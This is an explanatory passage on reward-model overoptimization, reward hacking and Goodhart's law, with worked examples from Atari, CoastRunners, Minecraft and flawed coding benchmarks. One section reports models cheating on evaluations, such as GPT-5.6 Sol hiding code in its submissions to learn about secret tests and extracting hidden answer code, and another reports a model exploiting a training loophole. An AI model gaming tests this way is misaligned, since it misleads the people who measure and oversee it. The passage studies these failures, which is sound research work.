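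The square root of the logarithm grows very slowly, rising by only about 40 percent when 600 comparisons become 300,000. The tallest of a million people is usually not much taller than the tallest of a thousand, because very tall people are so rare. Similarly, in Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, more comparisons let the chatbot choose from a larger set of answers, but the amount of drift a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

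The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so that case hardly distinguishes the two. Tests with larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. With either formula, the returns diminish quickly. The trend also held when noise changed a third of the gold model's labels.

Both experiments leave out people, which limits what we can learn from them. Human raters can get bored, and flattery can change what they want, but a gold reward model's scoring is fixed. The curves also measure only the error between the proxy and the source of its labels. If real raters prefer a confident wrong answer, a proxy that predicts their votes perfectly will still reward it.

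### Keeping the disagreement

A model that copied the average rater perfectly would still hide disagreement among raters. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Several methods try to keep the differences between raters that a single reward removes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a range of possible values for each answer instead of one number. They tried this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The pooled data didn't include which question each rater had been asked. The text explained 89 or 77 percent of the variation in value in models trained on only one kind of judgement, depending on the kind, but only 53 percent when the two were mixed, so the method detected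 that something was missing.

They then scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, which favours answers that look acceptable under either standard. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, an ordinary reward model scored the dangerous answer higher 25 percent of the time. With the cautious score, this fell to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped only from 68 to 66 percent. Caution makes sense when one side of a disagreement concerns serious harm, but it is less clearly right when people simply want different things.

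*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets raters call two options incomparable, as well as choosing one or calling them equal. Developers usually discard such cases. In the paper's model, each option has a separate value for every objective, and "incomparable" becomes likely when one option is much better on one objective and much worse on another. With one plausible choice of settings, if one car trip is 3 units better than another on both speed and safety, the rater chooses it 88 percent of the time. If it is 3 units better on speed but 3 units worse on safety, the rater answers "incomparable" 95 percent of the time.

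This answer shows the developer where the objectives conflict, but the model is harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that any model that treats incomparability this way loses convexity, the property that guarantees training can't get stuck in a poor solution. They also assume the designer knows the number of objectives. In other methods they describe, raters judge each objective separately or are told which weighting to apply.

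*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate reward model for each rater, or "teacher", and then a set of policies that give the teachers different weights. In one simulation, one teacher wants a running robot to go fast and another wants it to save energy. Each can pick a policy from the set afterwards. Across four simulated tasks, *LEMUR* came closer than five other methods to what the same agent achieved with the teachers' true rewards. An agent trained with a single reward model, built from everyone's pooled choices, made almost no progress.

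Part of this advantage arises because Adikari and colleagues count only the best policy in the set for each teacher. A method with six policies can include one specialized for each teacher, while a method with one policy has to satisfy both teachers with it. In the fairest comparison, with an older method that also trained six policies, *LEMUR* covered the range of trade-offs clearly better on one task and about equally well on the other three. Most of the teachers were programs. In the one test with people, two of the researchers made 200 choices each, which took less than half an hour and was enough to produce a recognizable compromise between a bounding gait and a crouching one.

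A set of policies works well if each person can have her own robot. If they have to share one, somebody still has to choose the weights. *LEMUR* normally combines the teachers by weighted sums, so it can miss compromises like the one in the valley. Separate reward models don't recover the strength of people's preferences either. If the 60 raters always choose A and the 40 always choose B, a reward model for each group learns only that its group is consistent. The two models then assign equally large reward differences between A and B, in opposite directions, although one group cares ten times as much.

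## When is a score the goal, and when is it only a sign of it?

Go players can determine who won without raters by counting their territory at the end of the game. The player with more wins, so a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss matches the goal by definition. Most scores don't match the goal this exactly. A computer can read a video game's points or the results of a software test just as easily, but these usually only correlate with what the designer wants.

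### Winning by half a point

Even the win/loss reward doesn't depend on the margin of victory. In Go, White gets a few extra points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent draws, so a player can win by half a point. AlphaZero received the same +1 reward for such a win as for a win by fifty points.

Suppose an agent can either defend or attack. Defending wins by half a point 95 percent of the time and loses by half a point otherwise. Attacking wins by about 30 points 85 percent of the time and loses by about 30 otherwise. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, defending is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average and attacking 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the agent defends. If the reward were the margin, defending would be worth 0.45 points on average and attacking about 21, so the agent would attack and lose three times as often. The mine owner with a debt had a goal like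 winning, since she cared about reaching a threshold and not about how far she passed it.

Rewarding a Go agent only for winning, regardless of the margin, is right for a tournament but less helpful for a student who wants to learn from the agent's games. When the agent is almost certain to win, nearly all sensible moves have the same expected reward, so the reward doesn't favor the move a teacher would call best. When the agent is certain to lose, the reward doesn't favor keeping the game close. A father who plays Go with his daughter every evening may mostly want her to enjoy it, in which case winning isn't his goal, although it is still the goal of the game.

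### Ghosts and pellets

Many video games keep a running score, which gives an agent far more feedback than one result at the end. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The networks received the screen image and a reward based on each change in the score, and they surpassed an expert human player on three of the games.

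Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for every game, but some games give a point at a time and others give thousands. A network learns by adjusting itself after each error, and large rewards cause large errors, so adjustments that suit one game can be far too big or too small for another. During training, they therefore replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell a large gain from a small one. A later version capped rewards at −1 and +1, and the practice became known as reward clipping.

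Clipping does no harm in Pong, where every point is worth 1 anyway. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that give chase. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the reward as 25 points for a pellet and up to 1,600 for a ghost. Ten pellets are worth 250 points, much less than a 1,600-point ghost. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1, so the ten pellets become worth ten times as much as the ghost, and the agent maximizes how often it scores instead of how many points it gets.

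The distortion was worse in Pitfall, a game with frequent small penalties and rare treasures. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), a penalty can be as small as −1, while a treasure brings between 2,000 and 5,000 points. A route with five −1 penalties and a 2,000-point treasure earns 1,995 points. Clipping reduces the treasure to 1 point, so the route's return becomes −4 and standing still is better. *Go-Explore* reports that clipping made learning nearly impossible in this game, and instead multiplied every reward by 0.001. The route is then worth 1.995, and the agent should take it. Unlike clipping, which can change the goal, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves it, as it did for the mining machine.

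Van Hasselt and colleagues found a more general way to avoid clipping. Their method continually rescales the values the network has to predict to keep them in a convenient range, then converts the predictions back to the original scale. With this method, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games. Its average score, measured relative to human play, was 34 percentage points higher, but the median difference was only 0.4 points, so a few games account for most of the gain.

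In some games, learning from the true score led to worse results. In Time Pilot, the agent that learned from actual points quickly shot down a large mothership, which brought many points and a new level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and in the long run it scored more. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) also found that clipping gave higher average scores than several other methods, and explains that collecting many rewards of any size suits the way many Atari games work. A designer can't count on this elsewhere. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that a clipped agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even if they come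 from very different situations.

### The boat that didn't finish

Clipping changes the score before it reaches the agent, but in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the agent's score was accurate and the problem was what it counted. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

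The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles, timing its turns to knock them over each time they came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally can't produce a score that high.

Suppose each target is worth 10 points. The course has 40 targets and takes 100 seconds, while a circle in the lagoon takes 5 seconds and hits 3 targets. In 100 seconds, an agent earns 400 points by completing the course or 600 by circling in the lagoon, so a better agent would only circle more efficiently.

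DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward along the way that makes a goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to every situation and the reward for a step is the new value, multiplied by the discount factor, minus the old value. If the value is the distance covered along the course, the boat gains reward as it moves forward and loses it as it drifts back. Without discounting, the rewards for a full circle add up to zero, as in the marathon runner's corrected scheme.

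OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate people, who nearly all try to finish, or having people judge its races. It also suggested training the agent on many racing games so that it could infer their usual goal. But OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road doesn't matter much where the stakes are higher.

Whether the agent played CoastRunners badly depends on whether the score is the goal or only a sign of it. A teenager who wants the top place on the high-score list should also go to the lagoon, because the score is her goal. OpenAI, however, was using the score as a sign of racing skill.

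### Twelve steps to a diamond

Rewarding an agent only for finishing can leave it with nothing to learn from, because an untrained agent may almost never succeed, as with the combination lock. A player who wants a diamond in the video game Minecraft, for example, starts in a new, randomly generated world and has to gather materials and make a series of tools before she can mine one. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that experienced people need about 20 minutes. The paper tested Dreamer, a program that learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on those predictions. Dreamer had at most 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, per attempt.

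Dreamer received rewards for milestones. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which copied the settings, lists twelve items worth +1 each. The first five are a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With that pickaxe, the player can mine cobblestone for a furnace and a stone pickaxe. She then needs iron ore to smelt into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamond.

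Suppose an untrained agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting each item once it has the previous one. It would find a diamond in one attempt out of a trillion, or about once every 57 million years of play if each attempt takes half an hour. If each item earns a reward, one attempt in ten brings a first reward. Once the agent can reliably get a log, it has a one-in-ten chance of getting the plank on each attempt, and the same applies to each later item.

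Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Several other programs got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. The experiment made the task easier by speeding up block breaking, since a learning program would rarely hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row.

These milestones are safer than the boat's targets because each item counts only once per attempt, so an agent gets no extra reward for chopping wood all day, and because the tools lead toward the diamond. If the designer's goal is the diamond, an agent can sometimes skip a step without harm. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which describes a later version of Dreamer, mentions an agent that got some iron from loot chests instead of mining it.

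The milestone score, which gives one point for each of 12 items ending with the diamond, is a poor measure of how often an agent gets diamonds. Suppose one agent always makes the iron pickaxe but never finds a diamond, so it averages 11. Another finds a diamond in 80 percent of its attempts and dies after five items in the rest, so it averages 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6. The second agent scores lower, although only it finds any diamonds. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* avoids this problem by also reporting how often each agent found a diamond.

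The milestones also have to be chosen by someone who knows how to reach the goal. Dreamer learned without the recordings of human play that an earlier program had needed, but someone who knew Minecraft wrote its list of milestones. The later version of Dreamer is still guided by intermediate tasks. A list like this may not exist for a problem that nobody has solved.

### When the tests are wrong

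Programmers have long checked code with tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Tests let a computer score an AI model's code without human raters, so developers use them both to compare models and as rewards in training. Like game scores, test results can mislead. Tests may fail correct code or check only part of what people want, and a model may get a high score without doing the task, as the boat did.

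The best-documented examples of wrong scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking anything that worked before. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent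 of the problems.

Most of the flawed problems had tests that depended on details the description didn't mention. One task was to add support for Python's type labels to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if it gave that function another name. Another 18.8 percent of the audited problems had tests for features beyond the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two others.

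The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, so we can't extend it to the whole set. It still amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 percent, which is close to the 80.9 percent where progress had slowed.

A faulty test does more damage when used as a reward than when used only to measure. Suppose a model in training writes ten solutions to the diagram problem. Six are correct, but only one of them happens to use the expected name. That one gets a reward of 1 and the other nine get 0, so training pushes the model away from five correct solutions and toward guessing the expected name. If none of the ten uses the name, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

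OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. Its July 2026 report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, withdraws the recommendation and estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated them and found 200 broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent check of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's higher estimate also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

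Models appear to pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound ones couldn't score above 70 percent, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

### When passing isn't enough

Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little and so accept an incomplete fix. For instance, a test might check that a web form accepts a valid date but not that it rejects the 31st of February. The engineers in OpenAI's audit named such tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the AI agents named them in 4.1 percent.

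Adding checks to lenient tests catches more incomplete fixes but can make the tests too strict, because each new check may require a detail that a good solution could handle differently. OpenAI says this difficulty arises because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to define what every acceptable solution must do.

Even thorough tests leave out much of what programmers want from code. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI models, examined 18 real tasks from two large software projects. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but needed changes before anyone could use it, because it lacked tests, ignored the project's formatting rules or was hard to maintain. METR concluded that automatic scores may overestimate what the agents can do. The sample was small and the agents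 are now old, so the study is better evidence that scores can overestimate ability than of how much they do so today.

The missing qualities resemble the margin in Go, except that the rules of Go make a narrow win a complete win, while no rule makes code complete when it works but is unreadable. A colleague who has to change that code next month will have to work out what it does.

### When a model gets the score without doing the task

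A student who has seen the exam paper beforehand may get full marks without understanding the subject. SWE-bench Verified uses public code that also appears in training data. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that its description didn't explicitly request. The model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had added this setting.

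OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the problems. All of them could reproduce some original fixes or descriptions in detail, and the Google model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI used a further model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

Memorization helps most where the tests are wrong. A model can't deduce that a function must be called "get_annotation", but it can reproduce the name if it has memorized the original fix. A flawed test can therefore rank a model that memorized the fix above one that reasons well. Models can also look answers up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions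 from the projects' records of past changes.

METR (2026) ran into a similar problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that agents in a cybersecurity test had mainly been trying to understand how the scorer worked.

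The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

Long tasks can have this much influence because METR has so few of them. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Suppose a model solves two of the five honestly, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate on these tasks is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if METR leaves out the attempts where it cheated, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls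 to 50 percent, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

Each of the three rules for scoring cheating can skew the estimate of a model's ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, but it may have cheated on the ones where it was stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets past the tests, which is an ability METR didn't set out to measure. All three results also depend on how much cheating METR caught, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under all three rules.

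METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the published report, though METR states that this didn't change its conclusions. METR also suspects that the amount of cheating depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so different wording might have given the same model a different time horizon.

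## Why does optimizing a proxy fail, and when does it work?

Optimizing a proxy often works. Agents trained on points learned to play many Atari games well, and using a reward model to pick answers gave better answers at first. But the racing boat drove in circles to collect points, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score fell when optimization went on too long.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now call this Goodhart's law and usually summarize it as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

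### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy reflects both the intended quantity and other factors, so selecting for the proxy also selects for those factors. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball coach who picks players by height alone and ends up with some tall players who aren't good at basketball.

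In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the intended quantity only within its usual range. A gardener may notice that her best-watered tomatoes grow biggest, but if she floods the bed, the plants will drown.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the intended quantity but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

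Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the measure. Some universities, for example, have turned down their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. GPT-5.6 Sol came much closer to such manipulation when it cheated on METR's tests.

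### What a reading of 4 is worth

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each candidate has a true value, and the instrument adds an error:

$$\text{proxy}=\text{value}+\text{error}$$

The value and the error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate has a reading of 4, the value and the error each account for half of it on average because they have the same distribution, so the candidate's expected value is only 2.

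A reading of 4 has an expected value of 2, so anyone who took it at face value will probably be disappointed. But a reading of 3 has an expected value of only 1.5, so the candidate with the 4 is still the better choice. Halving every reading doesn't change their order, so with errors like these the highest reading is the right choice, however many candidates there are.

Now suppose that in one reading out of a thousand, a fault in the instrument raises the error's standard deviation from 1 to 20. This roughly imitates a heavy-tailed error, which takes extreme values far more often than a bell curve would.

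| Reading | Expected value without the fault | Expected value with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.03 |

A working instrument almost never gives a reading of 8, so an 8 is strong evidence of a fault and almost no evidence about the candidate. If we pick the candidate with the highest reading out of 100, its expected value is about 1.7. If we pick from a million, about a thousand of the readings are faulty, the highest is almost certainly one of them, and the expected value drops to about 0.2. Searching more candidates has made the result worse, even though nobody manipulated the readings.

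Optimizing the proxy fails here because the error has a heavier tail than the value. If both were extreme equally often, the symmetry argument would apply again, and the value would on average be half the reading.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The faulty instrument is an example of the weak form. Its faults are unrelated to the candidates' value, so a candidate with a reading of 8 is about as good as a random pick.

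A designer who knew how often the instrument failed could correct for it and prefer a reading of 5 to one of 8. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat because Bayes' rule gives this correction. But a designer who has checked only a few hundred readings may never have seen the fault.

### When is a pair of rewards hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, leave probabilities aside and ask whether an improvement in the proxy could ever make things worse. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

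$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If chance plays no part in which rooms it cleans, this reward and the owner's are unhackable. The kitchen can offset at most one of the rooms that the reward counts, so the owner may be indifferent between two policies that the reward ranks, but she never prefers the one with the lower reward. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot then gets a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

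The first scheme stops being safe when the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an expected reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has an expected reward of 0 but is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every slight change to that policy's probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order, as grams of gold and kilograms of gold do.

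Two evenly sloping fields illustrate why optimizing a proxy can fail. A return is a sum of rewards multiplied by expected visits, so it rises steadily in one direction, like the height of such a field. Suppose the proxy rises toward the north and the intended quantity toward the northeast. Someone who walks west-northwest goes uphill on the first field and downhill on the second. Such a path exists unless both fields slope in exactly the same direction, and an open set of policies leaves room for a step along it. Considering only policies with close to the best proxy return doesn't help, because small steps are still possible among them.

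Summaries of the theorem sometimes leave out one of its conditions. The paper's own abstract mentions the case in which one reward is constant but not the case in which the rewards are equivalent. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, describes a proxy as unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, with no condition on the policies. The robot that never acts at random is a counterexample, because on its eight policies the reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable but not equivalent to the owner's.

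Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies and any reward, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the policies' average visits must not all lie on one line. For example, if the robot's only options are to clean the attic never, half the time or always, every reward that isn't constant ranks these three policies in that order or in reverse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a newly trained one and a reference policy. Two rewards may be unhackable on this pair even if they disagree about many policies outside it.

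A correct reward can also rank policies in the wrong order if the agent trains in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to this case and finds that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies offers less protection here than it does with a proxy reward, because the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee a safe simulator.

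### Hackable doesn't mean disastrous

Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not an agent would ever find either policy. Skalse and colleagues say this definition is arguably too strict. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change while doing so. A policy that did would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, so comparing it with an ordinary dishwashing policy makes the rewards hackable, even though nobody needs to worry about it.

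The definition also doesn't depend on how much is lost. Suppose a player is building a city in Minecraft that will be worth 100 points to her without help. One AI agent would raise this to 130 and another to 120, but the proxy scores the second higher. The rewards are hackable, yet either agent would leave her better off than no help.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale for such outcomes. Its upper point is the baseline value, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The lower point is the orthogonal value, the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want and that a very short program could describe. In Minecraft, every block might be random, or the whole world might be air. If V is the agent's performance, V_∅ the baseline value and V_⊥ the orthogonal value, then the performance is catastrophic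 to degree η when

$$V\le \eta\,V_\perp+(1-\eta)\,V_\varnothing$$

with η between 0 and 1. Suppose a world of random blocks is worth 0 to the player. An agent that breaks a vase and leaves her with 99 points is catastrophic only to degree 0.01. An agent that destroys half the city's value reaches degree 0.5.

Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that are indifferent to what people want, not malicious ones, so they don't use the worst possible outcome as the lower point. A world of random blocks lacks the player's city, but it is also very unlikely to contain the city she would hate most. In a small grid world with made-up preferences, they calculate an orthogonal value of 0 and a baseline value of about 7.8. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the good state people have already put the world in, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make.

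Their argument that very simple worlds are catastrophic is informal, and they admit that someone could construct a strange programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Knowing only that two rewards are hackable isn't enough to place the result on their scale of how bad an outcome is, because the agent's policy may be anywhere from helpful to ruinous.

### Leaving out the river

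In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study a proxy that includes some of the things people care about and omits others. As Skalse and colleagues summarize the result, optimizing such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low if marginal utility decreases and opportunity cost increases.

Decreasing marginal utility means that the more you have of something, the less another unit is worth. Increasing opportunity cost means that each further unit of one thing requires giving up more of the others. Suppose a valley uses the same land and machinery to produce gold and clean water, and its maximum output satisfies g² + w² = 200, where g is kilograms of gold and w is millions of litres of water. Doubling either one is worth 1 point to the town, so the total value is log₂ g + log₂ w. The machine gets a reward only for gold.

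| Gold | Water | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 14 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 14.11 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 14.14 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first 8 kg of extra gold takes only 4 million litres of the town's water and leaves the town better off. The next 4 kg takes 8 million litres, and after that a tenth of a kilogram takes a million. As the water runs out, the value to the town falls without limit, while the machine's reward still rises slightly.

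The example depends on each of these assumptions. If digging used nothing that the river depended on, digging more gold would not leave the town with less water. If a litre of water were always worth the same, the loss would be limited. With a value of g + w, for instance, the town would have 20 points at the best mixture and about 14 with no water. The machine also has to keep optimizing. A machine too weak to dig more than 10 kg would do exactly what the town wanted, and the town might take this as evidence that the reward was right.

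### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Omitting an attribute is only one way to get a reward wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt sorted mistaken proxies into three types. Suppose a city wants its self-driving cars to shorten everyone's journeys without braking harshly:

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
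| Misweighting | The proxy has the right parts in the wrong proportions | It barely penalizes harsh braking |
| Ontological | The proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea | It rewards average speed instead of short journeys |
| Scope | The proxy measures the right quantity in too small an area or period | It counts journeys on only one stretch of road |

Average speed can be a poor proxy for journey time. Suppose ten cars are on a motorway and two are waiting to join. If the two join, all twelve drive at 80 km/h. If a self-driving car blocks the slip road, the ten drive at 100 km/h and the two stand still. The average speed rises to about 83 km/h, even though two of the cars never arrive.

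Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies by hand for several simulated tasks and trained agents on them. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurred with five of the nine. In some cases the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer would have had little warning from the good results up to that point.

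These were small agents by today's standards. In their 2026 survey of large models, Wang and colleagues sort failures by what the model exploits instead of by what the designer got wrong. A model may exploit surface features (such as length), shortcuts that replace real reasoning, a judge's weaknesses, or the tests and tools around it. The two schemes are compatible, since an ontological error such as rewarding length lets a model exploit a surface feature.

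### Stopping in time

If the true reward rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report figures from a case where this would have helped. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

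With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training data and to 0.00 after two.

Deng and colleagues' remedy restricts how the model can change. They first train it briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they discard any part of an update that falls outside these directions. They tried this with one, five and ten directions.

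| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Best other method tested | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Stopping ordinary training at exactly the right moment would have kept 0.505, nearly as good as the restricted training after two passes. The restriction's main advantage is therefore that timing matters much less. To find the right moment, a designer needs some measure of the intended quantity that the loophole doesn't affect, even if it is impractical to use all the time. The restriction requires clean examples instead, and it works only if the directions learned from them are enough for the whole task. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers a single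 small model and one kind of loophole.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Standard RLHF penalizes a chatbot for drifting from the original model. *Correlated Proxies* derives a similar penalty from an explicit assumption about the intended quantity, namely that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r on the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Elsewhere they may differ by any amount. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the reference policy had. The proposed remedy is to maximize

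$$J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

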